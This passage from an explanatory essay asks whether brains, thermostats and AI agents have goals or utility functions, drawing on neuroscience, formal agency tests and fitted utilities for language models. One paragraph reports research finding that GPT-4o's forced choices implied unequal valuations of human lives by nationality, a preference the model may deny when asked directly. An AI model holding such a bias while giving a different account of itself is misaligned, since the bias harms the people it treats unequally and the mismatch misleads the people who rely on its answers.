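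Researchers also disagree about whether the cells carry a value for each option or only a comparison between options. In a 1999 experiment, neurons fired little for a middling option when the alternative was better, and a lot when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv say that most findings fit this pattern, and that a signal that depends on the alternative already contains a comparison. But Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, found cells whose response to one juice didn't depend on which other juice was available.

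*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* suggests how some of the findings might fit together. Offer value cells adjust their firing to the range of values on offer. With made-up numbers, a cell might add 10 spikes a second for each drop of juice when offers go up to 2 drops, but 2 when they go up to 10. If the rest of the brain didn't correct for this, a monkey would seem to lose interest in a juice whenever its range widened. The monkeys' preferences didn't change with the range, so something later in the circuit must make the correction.

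### Learning what to do without learning values

Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain may instead learn directly what to do. In an *actor-critic* model, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation, without learning separate values for the possible actions. If an action turns out better than expected, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It will always get the most juice, but nobody could tell from its weights that the second action gives more than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

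An experiment with people gives this idea some support. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to take the punishing one. This makes sense if they had learned to favour it over its partner, but not if they had learned how much each option was worth. They could also have made this mistake if their brains stored values relative to context, though, and Hayden and Niv accept that models with relative values can explain other effects of context.

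### Does the activity affect the choice?

A neuron could track value perfectly without influencing what the animal does. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad couldn't rule this out in 2006, and later researchers have tried to settle the question by interfering with the cells.

*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) reports that electrical stimulation has shown a causal link between the values represented in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex and their choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues used light to switch off a corresponding area in mice (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020). The mice then chose less consistently, and the relative value of the juices, as measured by their choices, shifted erratically.

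But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that rats chose as before when researchers switched off the middle part of the area. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, argue that animals don't need the area for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They think it represents the structure of a task, which helps an animal predict what will follow, including how valuable it will be. The results may conflict partly because species differ and parts of the area differ. Another possible reason is that other regions can do the same job, since *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists several that carry value signals.

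Even the positive results don't show that the brain adds up a total for each option. Switching off an area that compared the juices feature by feature would also disturb choices.

### Comparing before adding up

In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) designed a task to distinguish between these possibilities. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them. The screen showed two bars for each drink, one for sweetness and one for probability. A bar's colour determined whether greater height meant more or less of the attribute.

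These colours made some comparisons harder than others. If a monkey combines the two bars of each drink into a total, it should have trouble when taller means better for one bar and worse for the other. If it compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, it should have trouble when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, follow different rules. Perkins and Rich looked at trials in which one drink was both sweeter and more probable, so there was a right answer. The monkeys made more mistakes when bars of the same kind followed different rules, but no more than usual when the rules differed only between the bars within a drink.

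The recordings were consistent with the behaviour. Of 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, only about 10 per cent at any time responded to both attributes of the chosen drink as a neuron encoding their total value would. Almost none did so for the rejected drink. Between 20 and 30 per cent responded to a single attribute. When a monkey looked at one bar, the firing rose with the value of that attribute and fell with the value of the same attribute in the other drink.

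Hayden takes this as evidence that the brain compares before it evaluates, contrary to the standard view. He also notes that some step, not yet identified, has to turn the separate comparisons into a choice. Perkins and Rich found that the monkeys' choices fitted a weighted sum of sweetness and probability. With a weighted sum, comparing first always leads to the same choice as evaluating first, as it did for Ana. The monkeys' choices could therefore fit a utility function closely even if their brains never worked out the utility of a drink.

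The 10 per cent of neurons that did respond to both attributes leave room for doubt, and so does a study of another part of the brain. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom of economic choice theory*, tested the third of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on two monkeys. They took three gambles that a monkey ranked from best to worst, and found the mixture of the best and worst that it liked as much as the middle one. We used the same method to find that coffee was as good to Ana as a 60 per cent chance of tea. They then recorded from the *amygdala*, a region deep in the brain, while the monkeys did a task that involved no choices. The neurons responded to both the size and the probability of a reward, and they responded equally to options that the monkey liked equally.

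That is hard to explain as a comparison between two drinks, because the monkeys weren't choosing between drinks. But it is still a correlation, and it concerns only one of the four axioms.

### From correlation to calculation

Hayden and Niv propose a test that simple correlations can't pass. An experimenter shows an animal two pictures it has never seen together, each of which signals 0.1 ml of juice, and then a different picture that signals 0.2 ml. If a neuron carries the value of what is on offer, it should respond in the same way both times. If it responds to particular pictures instead, there is no reason to expect that. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run this test.

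Hayden and Niv also suggest changing an animal's preference without changing what the reward is worth, for example by repeatedly exposing it to one option. A neuron that carries value, not just preference, should respond as before. They report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change in such experiments. This test is less decisive, because a researcher who infers value from choices can say that the value changed too. Hayden and Niv admit that it isn't clear how to define value apart from preference.

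Stimulation could provide a stricter test if experimenters checked whether many choices shift together. If they could raise whatever in Ana's brain carries the utility of coffee from 0.6 to 0.7, she should refuse to trade a sure coffee for less than a 70 per cent chance of tea. She should also switch from X to Y, since Y would now be worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Her choices between lotteries without coffee should stay the same. If stimulation instead changed one entry in a table of choices, only that choice would change.

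But if Ana compares drink by drink, changing the weight she gives to coffee would shift her choices in the same way. To find out whether her brain works out a total, experimenters would have to show her Y alone, with probabilities she had never seen, and look for activity that matches 0.48. They could then alter that activity before X appeared, without affecting how she responds to coffee in general, and see whether her choice changed.

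## Artificial agents and tests for goals

A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a thermostat does fits any behavior, so it can't be evidence that the thermostat has a goal. People who build artificial agents want to predict what a system will do in situations nobody has tried, so they need claims about its goals that could turn out to be false. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers proposed several formal tests for goals, and we can apply four of them to the thermostat.

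### A robot that moves right ten times

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description gives an output for each input. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. An observer calculates how probable the system's behaviour is under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the one that makes the behaviour more probable.

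Suppose a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and it moves right ten times. It could be a device that always goes right or an agent that takes the shortest route to the right-hand wall. If the chance of a mistake at every step is 10 per cent under both hypotheses, the ten moves have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under either one. An observer who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the moves would therefore still think so afterwards.

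Then the robot meets a box and moves up to get round it. Under the device hypothesis, "up" is one of three possible mistakes, with a probability of 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033. Under the agent hypothesis, up and down are equally good, so "up" has a probability of 0.9/2 = 0.45. The move is 13.5 times as likely under the agent hypothesis, which raises the probability that the robot is an agent to 93 per cent.

This result reverses if the device is slightly more complicated. The rule "Go right, but if something is in the way, go up and then right" predicts the detour even better than the goal does. Orseau and colleagues therefore averaged over a large class of devices. In their experiments, a device reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move. This allows nearly 300 trillion rule tables, so no single table gets much weight in the average.

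By their formulas, ten moves right have a probability of 1/286 under the average device if the robot was already facing right. With four possible goals, one for each wall, the probability under the average agent is about 1/44. The observer would therefore favour the agent by 6.5 to 1 before the box appeared. If there were 26 possible goals and only one fitted the moves, the observer would favour neither. The result depends partly on how many goals the observer thought of beforehand.

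The experimental results also depended on the descriptions being compared. When a robot headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the test classified it as a device if agents had to keep a single goal, and as an agent if they could switch goals. The test gave a 92 per cent probability that a robot moving at random was a device, although neither description fitted it well.

Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. They also don't require an agent to compare outcomes internally. Their example is the network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network can choose good moves without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights. For a thermostat, the switching rule and the goal are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues place it on "the knife edge".

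### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They objected that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock doesn't meet their definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

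In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. A researcher can change either number and work out what the mouse ought to do:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
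| It slips the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that chooses right in the first case and learns to choose left in the other two passes the test. A mouse that always chooses right fails, although it gets just as much cheese in the first case. The mouse needs enough trials to discover each change, since even a person can't adapt to a change they don't know about.

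An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching in the same way if someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They draw a similar distinction for systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts a system to earn more reward. The training process is an agent, but the trained system usually isn't once its weights are fixed.

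A thermostat that predicts the room's temperature with the heater on and off is a harder case. It will also misuse the air conditioner until someone corrects its stored value for the heater's effect. If correcting that value counts as informing the thermostat, it passes the test. The simpler chip has no such value to correct. The test could therefore distinguish the two thermostats, but only after the researcher decides what counts as informing them.

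### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found that Kenton's test also depends on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is. The definition doesn't settle which ones to label. The same mouse can count as an agent in a diagram with these labels but not in one without them.

They replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese, which is equally often on its left and its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

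1. Choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here these behaviours are "go towards the cheese with probability p", one for each value of p.
3. Find the one that best predicts the mouse, here p = 0.8, and measure how much better it predicts than a coin toss.

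With natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The score means little if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, because any fixed behaviour then gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about the results of actions. For the same reason, they say scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful.

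A goal that is easy to reach tends to get a lower score. In one small grid world, the best policy scored 37.8 when the target was a single square and 16.8 when the target region was three squares long. Many ways of moving do well on an easy target, so reaching one is weaker evidence of a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues don't score a thermostat, but we can work out a simple case. Suppose a room is equally often too cold and too warm, and the thermostat always turns the heater on when it is too cold and off when it is too warm. If the room then always becomes comfortable, the thermostat scores 0.69 for comfort, as high as the perfect mouse. If we connect the thermostat to an air conditioner instead, the room never becomes comfortable, but the score is still 0.69. By this measure, a system that always gets the worst result is as goal-directed as one that always gets the best. MacDermott and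 colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

### A goal for every fixed behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a limit on all tests based on behaviour alone. They pair a system with an imagined environment that receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. The environment also sometimes registers a "success", which the system may not be able to detect. It represents both what the system "believes" and what it "wants". An observer may attribute this environment to the system if the system's behaviour gives the best chance of at least one success.

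By the theorem, any deterministic behaviour is the single best one in some imagined environment. For the robot that moved right ten times, we can imagine a world in which any other move would have made success permanently impossible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an attribution will rarely be useful, but they admit that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another.

An attributed belief can also differ from what a well-informed observer would believe. In an example adapted from theirs, a robot's first move succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes it to room X. Otherwise the move fails and takes it to room Y, which looks identical. To succeed on its next move, the robot must pull lever A if it is in X or lever B if it is in Y. A robot that needs only one success should pull B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were certain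 that it is in Y, although it is there only 10 per cent of the time.

McGregor and colleagues also separate acting on a belief from reasoning about it. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49, even though both beliefs describe the same jar. Their framework can't distinguish these beliefs. They suggest that information processing would matter to a theory that explained the pattern of a system's delays and errors.

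The four approaches treat our thermostat as follows:

| Approach | Thermostat with a heater | Same thermostat with an air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Device and agent descriptions are about equally good | Device, if agents seldom choose the worse action |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless we include its designers | It doesn't adapt, which is why it fails |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 in the simple case | 0.69, or −0.69 with the minus sign |
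| McGregor and colleagues | Acts as if it had a goal | Acts as if it had the same goal and still "believed" that the machine heats |

Every row applies equally to the metal strip and the chip that subtracts, since both switch at the same temperatures. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also checks how a system changes internally. POMDPs are decision problems in which an agent sees only part of its situation. An observer may call the system an agent if its internal states change as beliefs should and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. This test rules out more interpretations, but the observer still has to supply the problem the system is supposedly solving.

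### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals in language models by asking 23 of them what they preferred. Each question described two outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and the model could answer only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about a sample, choosing the pairs likely to be most informative.

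The same model can answer a question differently on different occasions, so they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. If a parrot has a mean of 1.5 and a goldfish 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time.

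This description can fail, because a model's preferences can form cycles, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random between the options in every pair, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples did. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models', and the larger models valued gambles closer to their expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

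Mazeika and colleagues asked questions with the options in both orders and combined the answers, which can hide the effect of order. A model that always answers "A" would look indifferent, because the combined record would show it choosing each outcome half the time. If another model always chose the parrot when it came first, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came second, the record would show it choosing the parrot 70 per cent of the time, which is wrong for both orders. Larger models answered more consistently across variations of a comparison, so this problem matters less for them.

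The wording of the question also matters. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from the forced choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they say the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. They take the forced choices to reveal values that don't show in its direct answers. But one could also conclude that the two kinds of question produce different answers, and that the utility function describes only the forced choices.

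The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60 per cent of cases. This suggests that the utilities apply beyond A-or-B questions, though many answers didn't fit them.

A good fit today doesn't guarantee a stable goal either. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a delay of n months divides a sum's value by 1 + kn. If k is 0.1, $1,500 in six months is worth about $940, so $1,000 now is better. If we postpone both payments by two years, the $1,500 is worth about $375 and the $1,000 about $294, so the larger sum is better. Someone with these preferences would plan to wait for the $1,500, then change their mind when the $1,000 became available.

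### Looking for the utilities inside

Mazeika and colleagues then trained *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a model's internal numbers, to predict the fitted utility of a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Since a probe is applied to one outcome at a time, it can't be detecting a comparison between two.

It could still be picking up something that only correlates with utility, such as how pleasant the text sounds, and the model might not use it to choose. The same doubt applied to the force that researchers inferred from the orbit-predicting networks.

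The test we imagined for Ana's utility of coffee would help here too. An experimenter would change the internal numbers that the probe reads without changing the text. If this raised the parrot's mean from 1.5 to 2, the model should choose the parrot over the goldfish about 93 per cent of the time instead of 84, and the parrot's chances against the other 498 outcomes should rise by the amounts the formula gives.

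Mazeika and colleagues tried to change one model's utilities to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that the change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. This is evidence that the model doesn't store a separate answer for every question but, as with Ana's drinks, it doesn't rule out that the model compares options feature by feature.

### Recovering a world from an agent's choices

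Mazeika's team inferred what a system values. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead inferred how an agent's surroundings work from the agent's choices and goals.

People use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers video generators and learned simulators, and that one can even view a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues mean something precise, which is an approximation to the probability that each action in each state will lead to each other state. Their theorem assumes that:

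- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- there are at least two actions, and the agent always makes the same choice given the same goal and history;
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

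An invented example shows how the proof works. Pulling a lever opens a gate 70 per cent of the time, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer gives a robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the gate open *at most* k times in ten pulls, or press a blue button and have it open *more than* k times. The observer repeats this for different values of k:

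| k | Chance of success with red | Chance with blue | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A robot that chooses well switches from blue to red at 7, so the observer can infer that the gate opens about seven times in ten. Longer goals give better estimates. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

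√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.22 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

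The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly even though an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat either, because nobody can give a thermostat a new goal that takes several steps.

They consider their result stronger than Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, which a policy can satisfy by doing the same thing in every state. They also contrast it with theorems about fitting beliefs and a utility function to an agent's choices. Such a fit may be possible even for an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about its surroundings. The lever's 70 per cent, however, is a fact about the lever, and we can infer it from the robot's choices only because the robot succeeds.

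### What the recovered model leaves open

The robot could pass the lever test with a list that assigns "blue" to k from 0 to 6 and "red" to k from 7 to 9. An observer can recover the 70 per cent from this list, but the robot doesn't store that number or calculate any probabilities. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. A list covering every goal of a hundred steps would be too long to store, so a real agent would need a more compact method, which might or might not include a separate model that it consults.

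*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments for other agents, cites a 2025 proof of this kind as showing that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". Under the theorem's assumptions, that is a fair summary if "world model" means information that an observer could recover, but it overstates the result if the term means a part of the agent that makes predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see their whole environment, but how much an agent sees doesn't determine whether it uses a list or a calculation.

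Researchers can look for that difference by changing an agent's internal states and watching what it does. Richens and colleagues warn that this can become circular, because expecting an agent to adapt consistently comes close to assuming it has a causal model. The warning applies less when the researcher observes the adaptation rather than assuming it.

Suppose someone repairs the lever so that it opens the gate 90 per cent of the time. With goals of a hundred pulls, the best button changes from red to blue for all 20 values of k from 70 to 89. A robot that works from a list needs 20 new entries, while a robot that calculates from a stored probability needs one new number. If a researcher changed one internal quantity and all 20 choices changed together, that would be good evidence that the robot calculates its choices from that quantity.
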